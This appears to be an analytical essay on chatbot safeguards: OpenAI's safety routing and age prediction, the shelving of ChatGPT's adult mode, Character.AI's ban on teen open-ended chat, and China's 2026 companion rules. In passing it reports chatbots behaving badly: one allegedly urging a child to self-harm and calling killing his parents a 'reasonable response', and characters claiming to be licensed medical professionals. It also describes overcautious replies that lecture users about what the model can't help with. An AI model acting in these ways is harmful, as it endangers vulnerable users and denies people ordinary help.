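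OpenAI illustrated the problem with a question about why someone couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling the person that they were "not broken". The user had only asked about dating, and the reply treated them as fragile, which was what people had found insulting about safety routing. GPT-5.3 Instant began with the city, though it still told the user that such difficulties were usually "not a personal failure". In another example, about long-distance archery, the older model began with a long explanation of what it couldn't help with, while the newer one just asked about the bow and the distance.

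A reviewer then gave both models the same prompts. TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty* reported that some of the awkward caveats remained. OpenAI adjusted the style again later in March and in May.

These updates changed the default model but not the router. They could still affect people whose messages OpenAI rerouted, because the company had been sending many sensitive messages to its default model since October. If OpenAI kept sending those messages to later default models, a less preachy default would also have made rerouting less unpleasant.

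OpenAI addressed the threshold for caution more directly in May. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to judge the risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others from a whole conversation, and sometimes from several. The stated aim is to notice serious warning signs "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". More context could spare someone like Dana unnecessary caution, since nothing else she wrote suggested danger. It could also make ChatGPT more likely to treat an innocent message as a warning sign when it comes from someone who had a bad night last week.

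OpenAI carries information between conversations in *safety summaries*, short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In its own tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes. The announcement does not describe a way for users to read or correct them. The company found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which is some evidence that the summaries don't make replies more cautious in general. But an average over everyday chats could easily hide a worse experience for a small group.

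### Safety routing in late 2026

By 2026 users could switch off ordinary automatic selection, according to TechRadar. In September OpenAI went further and stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro subscribers from its fast mode to its reasoning mode, though they could choose the reasoning mode themselves. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* add that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

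The September entry does not explain what counts as a safety purpose or how users can tell that a switch has happened. For organisations, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says older models "may still route requests automatically" for safety, among other reasons. The main help page for choosing a model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, does not mention switching models when emotional topics come up. It tells subscribers that selecting GPT-5.6 Sol "keeps your conversation on GPT-5.6", so a person who read only that page would have no reason to expect a switch.

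Routing may matter less now than it did in 2025, because GPT-4o is gone and OpenAI has trained its newer models to handle distress themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to eventually combine the fast and reasoning models into one. A single model could become more guarded mid-conversation without any switch. Users who asked which model was active would get an honest answer but still not know why its manner had changed.

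### Reminders and switches that users can see

ChatGPT's break reminders are easier to recognise than a routed reply. They don't change the model's words, so a user can see what OpenAI has added and ignore it. A model can also give similar advice without any announced feature behind it. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (May 2026) reported that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why Claude was doing this. A user who gets such advice can't assume that the company has decided they need rest.

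Anthropic tells users when it switches models for safety. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 that looks risky may go to a less capable model. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. If users turn automatic switching off, the safety check still runs, but it pauses the conversation so that they can edit the message or send it to the other model themselves. OpenAI has similarly paused some conversations with agents running on GPT-6 Astra so that the user can review them when the agent may have misread its instructions.

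Anthropic's system is meant to prevent misuse, such as cyberattacks, not to protect the user's mental health. A notice that mentioned safety might upset someone who had just written about a death in the family, and a pause could endanger someone in crisis who needs an immediate answer. A plain label with the model's name would carry much less risk. Dana would have known why one reply sounded different, without learning that software had classified her as distressed.

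## Sorting users by age: Character.AI's ban and ChatGPT's shelved adult mode

Unlike safety routing, which works on one message at a time, sorting users by age changes the whole product for anyone the company believes to be under 18. It is supposed to leave the product unchanged for adults. Two plans announced in October 2025 depended on this sorting. OpenAI promised erotica to adults, and two weeks later Character.AI said it would remove its main feature for teenagers.

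### Why Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers

Several families were already suing Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued first, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide minutes after an exchange with one of its chatbots. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes another suit, in which two Texas families accused the company of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had urged one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affected children.

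Harmful content wasn't the company's only stated concern. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said reporters and regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A filter can block a violent or sexual reply, but if long, open-ended conversation is itself a risk, better filters won't protect a 14-year-old who spends most of the day talking to an affectionate character.

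SiliconANGLE put minors at about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or 2 million people. The true number may have been higher, since any count that relied on stated birthdays would leave out teenagers who had claimed to be adults. Dupré reports in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* that the company had consistently refused to give journalists data on its users' ages.

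Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that closing open-ended chat to under-18s "wasn't a very hard decision", according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. But the company apologised to teenagers and said that it did not take the step "lightly", BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reports. Anand also stressed that the company was not closing the whole app to under-18s, so reports of a complete ban were wrong.

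The families and their lawyers gave the ban a mixed welcome. Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Garcia said the age-checking plan was "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work. Meetali Jain, who represents several of the plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but said the product should have launched with age limits.

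### The wind-down and Stories

Teenagers had 27 days' notice, nearly twice what OpenAI later gave ChatGPT subscribers before it retired GPT-4o. Character.AI said it would lower the initial two-hour daily limit over the following weeks. It began closing open-ended chat in the United States on 24 November, then in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

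Jain had criticised the company for not addressing the "possible psychological impact of suddenly disabling access". The falling time limit partly met this objection and was gentler than the overnight changes to Replika and ChatGPT. Teenagers could also still read their earlier chats but not add to them, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

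The company launched Stories as a replacement on 25 November (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). A user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then moves through an illustrated plot. In the story that TechRadar's reviewer tried, each decision had three options. The reviewer found this restrictive and thought the company might need something between free conversation and a fixed set of choices.

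That middle ground would be hard to find. Stories is safer mainly because teenagers can't confide in a character or ask it for comfort, which many of them had used the app to do.

### How teenagers reacted

Some teenagers grieved much as Replika's users had. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." A 13-year-old described losing "the memories I had with these bots". Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

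On the Character.AI forum that Dupré read, angry users who said they were minors blamed parents, the developers and one another. "I very much blame my own fellow teenagers over anything," one wrote. But several supported the ban. One of them, who had tried to quit and failed, wrote, "Having it taken away is for the better."

A third user held both views. This teenager reported spending 13 hours a day on Character.AI and thought it had stunted their learning and social skills. They also described severe depression and said of the app, "It kinda keeps me alive." Continued use and sudden withdrawal could both be dangerous for someone in that position. A company that knows only a user's age cannot tell this teenager from one who wrote fan fiction for an hour at weekends.

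These are a handful of anonymous posts, so they can't show how many teenagers held each view. But some of the people Character.AI restricted agreed with the restriction and said they could not have imposed it on themselves, whereas members of #keep4o mostly denied that they needed protecting.

Character.AI did not reverse the ban or exempt existing teenage users. In *What is Character AI?*, a guide for parents, the online safety organisation Internet Matters confirms that under-18s still cannot hold open-ended conversations and can only view videos and ready-made scenes. One remaining problem is that teenagers can still see the opening messages of characters they cannot talk to, including some that depict Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell.

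The protest was unlikely to succeed. Luka and OpenAI had restored features for adults, many of them paying customers, but Character.AI would have had to restore a feature for children while families were suing it. A bill to ban AI companions for minors had reached the Senate the same week as the announcement. Restoring open-ended chat for teenagers would also have given the families' lawyers a strong argument, because the company had publicly questioned offering it to them even with perfect filters.

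### What adults on Character.AI objected to

Adults had long complained that the number of children on Character.AI made it worse, so many liked the ban in principle but objected to proving their age. The company planned to estimate ages with its own software, which looked at how people used the service and, according to EMARKETER, at the type of character they chose. It would also use Persona, an identity-checking company that could ask for government ID.

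One 20-year-old wrote that there was "no way in hell" they would give a chatbot site their ID. Others cited recent data leaks at the chat service Discord and the app Tea. Kuyda cited a similar risk when she rejected ID checks for Replika.

The campaign group ParentsTogether found that Character.AI's early checks covered existing children's accounts but not new accounts that claimed to belong to adults, so a teenager could get round the ban by signing up again with a different birthday. The company seems to have tightened this later. Internet Matters now says that anyone who wants to chat must pass a selfie check, and that the company asks for ID if the selfie is inconclusive.

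By May 2026 many adult users were protesting openly, but age checks were only one cause. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* lists "invasive age verification" alongside new content filters, heavy advertising, tighter limits on free use and the removal of several popular models. A company thread asking for feedback on the replacement model, PipSqueak 2, drew 1,000 comments, almost all of them negative. Users set up separate forums, such as CharacterAIRevolution and CharacteraiResistance, to organise resistance or find another app.

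Only some of these changes were wellbeing safeguards. Advertisements and usage limits bring in or save money. Filters and age checks were at least partly a response to legal pressure, which by then included a lawsuit from Pennsylvania over characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals. The new model may have been cheaper, safer or both. Users experienced them all as one decline, which made it harder for the company to defend the changes that protected people. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI was bankrupt by October, but it is hard to say how much the age rules contributed because so many changes arrived close together.

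### What OpenAI promised adults

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He also promised a version that would act more like a friend and be very "human-like" for people who wanted that. Two months earlier, he had said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

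Altman defended the plan the next day by comparing it to film ratings. He wanted "more user freedom for adults" and new limits for teenagers (Fortune, 2025). Age sorting mainly appeals to a company facing lawsuits over children and complaints from adults about overcautious replies because it appears to satisfy both groups, which a single set of rules cannot do. Age limits are also familiar. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared Character.AI's ban to the ratings that film and video-game companies use.

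OpenAI also had a financial reason to sort users by age. Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Sorting by age let OpenAI pursue that business while presenting itself as stricter with teenagers.

However, the film comparison is limited because a chatbot, unlike a film, responds to the person using it and can continue for months. Ratings deal well with unsuitable content, but Character.AI's announcement two weeks later was about the effects of the conversation itself.

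The businessman Mark Cuban raised a more practical objection. "I don't see how OpenAI can age gate successfully enough," he wrote, predicting that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT. He also doubted that the content was safe for young adults. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would treat users as under 18 whenever it could not confidently confirm that they were adults, and would give adults ways to prove their age.

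### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model bases its estimate on how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. A later help page also lists the general topics they discuss as a factor. If the model estimates that the owner may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay.

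Each signal is only a rough clue. A teacher who uses ChatGPT in the evenings to write algebra exercises might look like a pupil doing homework. A 16-year-old who asks about tax and uses ChatGPT at midday might look like an adult.

ChatGPT's age detection soon made mistakes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version and resented having to give up some privacy to leave it. They could restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, which Character.AI also used.

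Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, described age prediction as preparation for adult content. Adults waiting for the erotic version of ChatGPT therefore got the restriction first. OpenAI asked some adults to prove their age while the version meant to justify the check was still only promised.

### The advisers' warning and the shelving of adult mode

OpenAI had announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside advisers, hours before Altman's October post. In January the company briefed the council on adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that all eight members objected. They warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to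 the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

The Journal also reported that employees worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the displacement of real relationships. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, audio or video, which would have avoided some risks but not the ones these employees raised.

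OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, shortly after she raised concerns about adult mode, according to the Journal's report, relayed by TechRadar. OpenAI said it dismissed her over a discrimination allegation and that the decision had nothing to do with her objections. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The timing is suggestive, but the public evidence doesn't establish who is right.

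OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode twice. In December Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company delayed it again to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users", but said it was still coming. *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026) reported the second delay on 10 March.

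On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises several reasons from that report:

- Engineers had trouble getting explicit text from models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they used datasets with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.
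- Some employees doubted that the work fitted OpenAI's mission, and advisers feared unhealthy attachments.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

OpenAI told the Financial Times it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The council had raised similar concerns in January, but its objection did not stop the project then. Work stopped after technical problems mounted and investors questioned the returns, in the same week that OpenAI dropped Sora, its video app. The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive, which is plausible, but the order of events can't prove it.

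Users had little to do with the reversal. The pressure described in these reports came from advisers, employees and investors. Adults who had wanted the feature had not lost a companion and had no working version to ask for back. In September 2026, A Crítica reported that ChatGPT still applied its ordinary restrictions to requests for erotica.

### How many teenagers age prediction might miss

The Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that comes to

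0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors.

This is the number who might have had access to the adult version, not the number who would have used it. The error rate may also have improved since. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The Next Web cites the Financial Times for a different figure, an error rate of about 10%, which it interprets as a share of all users. The two figures may measure different things, since a system could be wrong about 10% of all users and still miss many more than 10% of the minors.

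The risk of letting children in also depended on what Altman meant by "verified" adults. If OpenAI had asked everyone who wanted erotica for a selfie or ID, a 15-year-old whom the prediction model mistook for an adult would have faced another check. But The Next Web describes a plan that relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks. Under that plan, a mistaken prediction could have been enough to let a child in.

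OpenAI can miss fewer minors without improving its model. Suppose the model scores each account on how likely its owner is to be under 18, and everyone above a certain score gets the teenage version. Lowering that cut-off catches more minors but also gives more adults the teenage version. The table assumes 100 million minors and 700 million adults, and all its error rates are invented except the reported 12%.

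| Cut-off | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults' share of accounts in the teenage version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12% (12 million) | 3% (21 million) | 19% |
| Stricter | 5% (5 million) | 10% (70 million) | 42% |
| Very strict | 2% (2 million) | 25% (175 million) | 64% |

Moving from the lenient cut-off to the stricter one protects 7 million more minors and misclassifies 49 million more adults, or seven adults for each extra minor. The next step misclassifies 35 adults for each extra minor. The ratio rises because the remaining minors look most like adults, so the system has to misclassify many more adults to reach them. At the very strict setting, most people in the teenage version would be over 18.

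OpenAI accepts more errors of this kind by choosing the safer version when in doubt. This policy makes sense if the main inconvenience to an adult is taking a selfie. It looks worse if the adult refuses to send one, or if the teenage version removes something they rely on.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI turned its under-18 restrictions into a product called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot is meant to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings.

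An adult can also end up in the teenage version after months of ordinary use. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, warns that a changed prediction can move an account out of the adult version. OpenAI then emails the owner to ask them to verify their age. For someone attached to a particular way of talking with ChatGPT, this could feel like the sudden changes at Replika, but it happens to one account at a time, so other people on a forum may not have noticed any change.

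In October, testers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, called the new version "unsafe" and said it posed an "unacceptable risk" to teenagers. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes. He said parents would expect the chatbot to alert them to trouble, avoid acting like a friend and help children learn, but in all three respects it was not "acting that differently" from the earlier version.

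This weakens Elgan's charge that OpenAI had a safer ChatGPT and was withholding it from adults. If the tests are right, OpenAI had announced a safer version but had not yet fully built one. It also means accurate age prediction would not be enough to protect teenagers, because those correctly identified would still get a product with many of the old faults.

### Privacy and vulnerable adults

A company can make fewer mistakes about age if it collects better evidence, but better evidence is usually more intrusive. Persona may ask ChatGPT users for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. This limits what a leak at OpenAI could expose, but users still have to trust Persona, which they did not choose.

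Predicting age from behaviour avoids asking users for documents, but it requires the company to study how everyone uses the service, including people who have never asked for adult content. ChatGPT users can stop OpenAI from running these predictions on their accounts by verifying their age, but verification also involves a loss of privacy.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues against extending age verification and blanket bans from social media to chatbots. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But some of these also depend on knowing who is a child. *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (The Vindicator, 2026) points out that the child protections in a legal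 settlement by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are of little use if the company can't identify its young users. A safeguard that applies to everyone avoids this problem, but it also restricts adults, whose freedom age sorting was meant to preserve.

Even perfect age checks would only keep minors out of adult mode. They would not address the council's other warning, that adults could become dependent on an erotic companion. Jain similarly criticized Character.AI's ban for leaving the product's design unchanged for adults who were also "susceptible to the manipulation". She expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern them. Most of the people in the November 2025 suits against OpenAI were already adults.

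Age is a reasonable guide to vulnerability across a large population, because teenagers on average have less impulse control and less experience of relationships, but it is a much weaker guide for any one person. A bereaved 45-year-old who talks to an AI companion all night may be in more danger than a cheerful 17-year-old who uses it to practise Spanish, but an age rule restricts only the 17-year-old. ChatGPT moves such a teenager out of its under-18 version once a verified date of birth shows that they have turned 18, or once the system otherwise classifies them as an adult.

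## Safeguards required by law: China's companion shutdowns of July 2026

Unlike age limits, China's rules on AI companions also protect adults. Since 15 July 2026, they have barred companies from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age, with stricter protections for minors. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent went further and closed custom personas to everyone.

### What the rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The regulator had published a draft at the end of 2025. When the rules were still in draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that their burden would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or "virtually all chatbots".

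The final Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's account of the text, lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research as exclusions. These are exempt only if they don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, so labelling a product as one of them isn't enough. An English tutoring service, for example, may be covered if it also offers ongoing companionship.

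Article 8 contains the most important ban for adults. In Latham & Watkins' translation, it forbids "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction" and damaging users' real relationships. That translation joins the two parts with "and", but *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools*, published by the American law and policy site Just Security, treats damage to relationships as an alternative. The Chinese wording given by 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, has only a comma between them. If a violation requires both parts, a companion that someone relies on heavily might be lawful as long as it doesn't damage their real relationships. If either part is sufficient, inducing dependence alone breaks the rule.

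The Measures also prohibit providers from designing a service to replace real social contact or control users' psychology, but they do not ban adults from having an AI partner.

| | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives | Allowed | Banned |
| Other companion services | Allowed | Only in a restricted "minor mode", with a guardian's consent for under-14s |
| Inducing emotional dependence | Banned | Banned |
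| Long sessions | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | The same reminder, plus time limits |
| Danger to life | Provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | The same |

Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a user of any age shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), which reproduces an Economic Observer report, says that a human must also take over when a user shows signs of self-harm, but Latham & Watkins do not list this duty.

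A provider must carry out a safety assessment before it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing product. It must repeat the assessment when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider submits its report to the provincial internet regulator, covering topics such as crisis handling, users' ages and how long they use the service. According to Just Security, the report does not score emotional dependence as a separate category. Companies therefore must avoid inducing dependence but have no official way to measure it.

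The fines are tiny for companies of this size. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) gives a maximum of 100,000 yuan for ordinary violations and 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for those that harm someone's life or health. The authorities can do more damage by stopping a provider from registering new users or ordering it to close the service. App stores must also check the provider's safety filings and can remove its app.

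### What Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao closed

Tencent acted first, removing the custom personas from its Yuanbao assistant two weeks before the Measures took effect. ByteDance notified Doubao users on the evening of Friday 3 July, and Alibaba notified Qwen users the next day.

| App | Notice | What closed | Old conversations | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Not reported | Agent service, 30 June | Not reported | Not reported |
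| Qwen | 6 days for companions and user-made personas, 11 for other agents | Companions and user-made personas, 10 July; other agents, 15 July | Inaccessible once each service closed | None reported |
| Doubao | 12 days | All agents, 15 July | Viewable until 15 October | Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app |

The companies had known the final text of the rules for 12 weeks by then. They may have been waiting for guidance, but they gave users only a few days' notice. Qwen attributed its 10 July closure to "feature upgrades and maintenance", according to 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026). This explanation was as uninformative as ByteDance's.

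Both companies told users to save anything important by taking screenshots or exporting text. Doubao had no way to export everything at once. 虎嗅网 describes a user with tens of thousands of messages who would have had to scroll through them and select each one.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, where they could create new characters. Users could import some of their old messages, but not the persona's memory. One graduate student had spent 673 days talking to a persona that another user had made and could not move any of those conversations, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a feature on people who lost AI partners. Users who rebuilt their companions found that the voice, reasoning and memory were different. Another user gave up on Maoxiang because its free allowance ran out after 15 to 20 minutes, after which users could wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe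 for 25 yuan a month.

Maoxiang's age checks also weaken the case for the closure as a child-protection measure. Just Security found that the app's privacy policy of 15 July said only that it "may" verify age, and that users could trigger minor mode by identifying themselves as under age. Minor mode was strict, leaving only four characters, all teachers or study helpers, but a child who claimed to be an adult might never see it.

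### Why companies went further than the law

A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct cause of Doubao's closure and that the risk was too great. The employee cited spoken-English tutors, which some users had coaxed into romances. A persona could therefore be exempt when created but become a companion later.

Checking for this would have taken a lot of work. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 133,000 hours. Software could do it faster, but checking the settings alone would not show how a persona had come to behave in conversation.

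Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, similarly explained in *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026) that platforms could not inspect every persona for hidden emotional features, so they shut off access to be safe. Zhang also said there were no numerical standards for deciding when a service induces addiction or when a user's emotions require human help. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) likewise reports that the authorities had not issued detailed standards when the companies announced the closures.

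It was also unclear who was responsible for a user-made persona, since the user writes the character but the platform supplies the model and the app. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese academic journal, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures for leaving the position of regulated parties unclear and recommend different duties for direct and indirect providers. Without that distinction, a platform has reason to fear liability for millions of characters it did not write.

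The analyst Tian Feng told 冯 that this liability had no upper limit. Tian cited a Shanghai campaign that had removed 14,000 agents by late June as evidence that platforms could not police their own. The figure is weak evidence about emotional dependence, though, because 羊城晚报 reports that the campaign's targets included gambling agents and tools for digitally undressing people.

Lv reports that some users asked why ByteDance and Alibaba had not simply checked identities or charged for access. Either measure could have kept some minors out. But Article 8 also protects adults, so even a company with perfect age checks would have had to decide how much affection to allow.

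Legal uncertainty does not fully explain the shutdowns, because other companies accepted the risk. MiniMax, whose companion app Xingye competes with Maoxiang, told the Economic Observer that it planned no major changes. By August the companion apps EVE and MoMood required adults to enter a name, an identity number and an emergency contact, according to *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), an article in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*. Some apps also locked minors out between 10 pm and 6 am.

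The difference is probably due to what each company had to lose. Companionship is a companion app's whole business, whereas Doubao could close its personas and keep most of its hundreds of millions of users. The personas were also becoming expensive, according to someone at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, who told the newspaper that features beyond text had sharply raised the cost of conversations, many of which were free. The lawyer He Qianggao called "physical isolation", meaning a separate app for companions, the cleanest legal solution. ByteDance could still earn money from companionship through Maoxiang, with less legal risk to its main app.

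The shutdowns may not have made users safer. The big platforms removed their personas almost overnight while smaller apps kept running, and Just Security warns that people may move to apps that are slower to comply. 冯 found one small app still offering sexualised characters after 15 July, despite its new identity checks.

### Grief, complaints and "digital intellectual property"

Zhan Wei discovered the closure three days late. She had been arranging a relative's funeral and wanted to talk to the persona she had made in late 2024, but could no longer open the conversation. She told 冷杉RECORD that there had been no proper goodbye. An in-app notice doesn't help people who don't open the app during those 12 days.

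Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, said she could understand the business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown but objected to its abruptness, telling Sixth Tone that the decision "effectively ended our relationship". She had been talking to her companion, based on a video-game character, for more than five hours a day, and credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt.

Another woman's account supports both the regulators and their critics. She had modelled a persona on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She described the habit as an addiction that made her cling to the past. Yet the closure devastated her. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights and said she would gladly pay if Doubao reopened the feature. Her dependence was the kind of harm the Measures are meant to prevent, but the sudden closure gave her no help in recovering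 from it.

Protesters uninstalled the apps, left bad reviews for the replacements and filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer sites. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) describes a social media campaign urging people to call the companies and the authorities. One young man ordered 500 grams of fresh cow dung to be delivered to a platform founder's address.

Some users may also have gone to court. 冷杉RECORD says people were suing the platforms, but names no court or case. It also describes users pasting unverified news of "lawsuits" into comment sections. Its account is weak evidence that a court had accepted any claim.

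During the campaign, many users stopped talking about love and adopted a slogan that said, roughly, that they had no emotional dependence on their agents and were defending their "digital intellectual property". They hoped this would win support from people who found AI relationships embarrassing. It also had a legal advantage, because under rules against emotional dependence, saying "you are destroying my work" doesn't supply evidence for the closure the way "I can't live without him" does.

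The property argument is strongest for users who spent days writing a character and adjusting its voice, and much weaker for those who used a public persona made by a stranger. Even users who owned a character's full description would not necessarily have a right to make ByteDance keep running the model behind it. Ownership could support a demand for a copy, but users were mainly grieving the loss of their ongoing conversations.

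Some parents were relieved. The *People's Daily* article describes a mother, under the name Liu Qin, whose son had become fascinated by AI chat before he started school. He stayed up late talking to it, lost interest in playing outside and became irritable. This account comes from an official newspaper explaining the benefits of the rules, and one case can't establish that AI chat caused the boy's behaviour. But it shows why parents and adult users could see the same closure so differently.

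Other people suspected a hidden motive. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told Fu that the government bans any app that makes women too absorbed to have children. China does want a higher birth rate, but Song's explanation is a suspicion, and there are simpler ones. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, pointed to China's tradition of paternalistic rules that try to prevent problems early, and to American suicides involving AI companions. The Measures also encourage companion services for older people, which suggests that officials don't object to artificial companionship as such.

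### What protest could still change

According to 冷杉RECORD, the platforms had not responded publicly to the protests by mid-August. ByteDance did not change its October deadline. On 15 October, 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) reminded Doubao users that they had little time left to save their conversations and noted that there was still no way to move a complete character and its memories.

In the version of ByteDance's notice given by IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), the company said that after 15 October it would handle the data under its privacy policy and users could no longer view or restore it in Doubao. Many reports called 15 October a deletion date, but in this version ByteDance did not say when, or whether, it would erase every copy. There is no public confirmation of what it did with the data afterwards.

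No platform or regulator is known to have given way by early December. If anything, regulators had become stricter. On 20 July the Cyberspace Administration announced a campaign against AI apps that offered suggestive or vulgar characters.

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in a day because the withdrawal was its own decision. ByteDance could legally offer adult personas in Doubao again, but it would have to assess the feature's safety, report to the regulator and accept the uncertainty over Article 8. Users therefore had to persuade ByteDance to take on legal risk, not just admit a mistake. Luka had been freer than ByteDance because Italy's order did not stop it from restoring erotic roleplay outside Italy.

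This moves much of the dispute to regulators. They could make adult personas easier to offer without repealing anything, for example by defining dependence or stating that a platform is not responsible every time a user flirts with an English tutor. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told 郭 that regulators still needed to work out detailed supervision and supporting standards. Trying to influence those standards is now more promising for users than posting more bad reviews of Maoxiang.

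The public could comment on the draft over the winter. But the companies didn't announce the closures until July, so most users could not have known during the consultation that their own companions were at risk.

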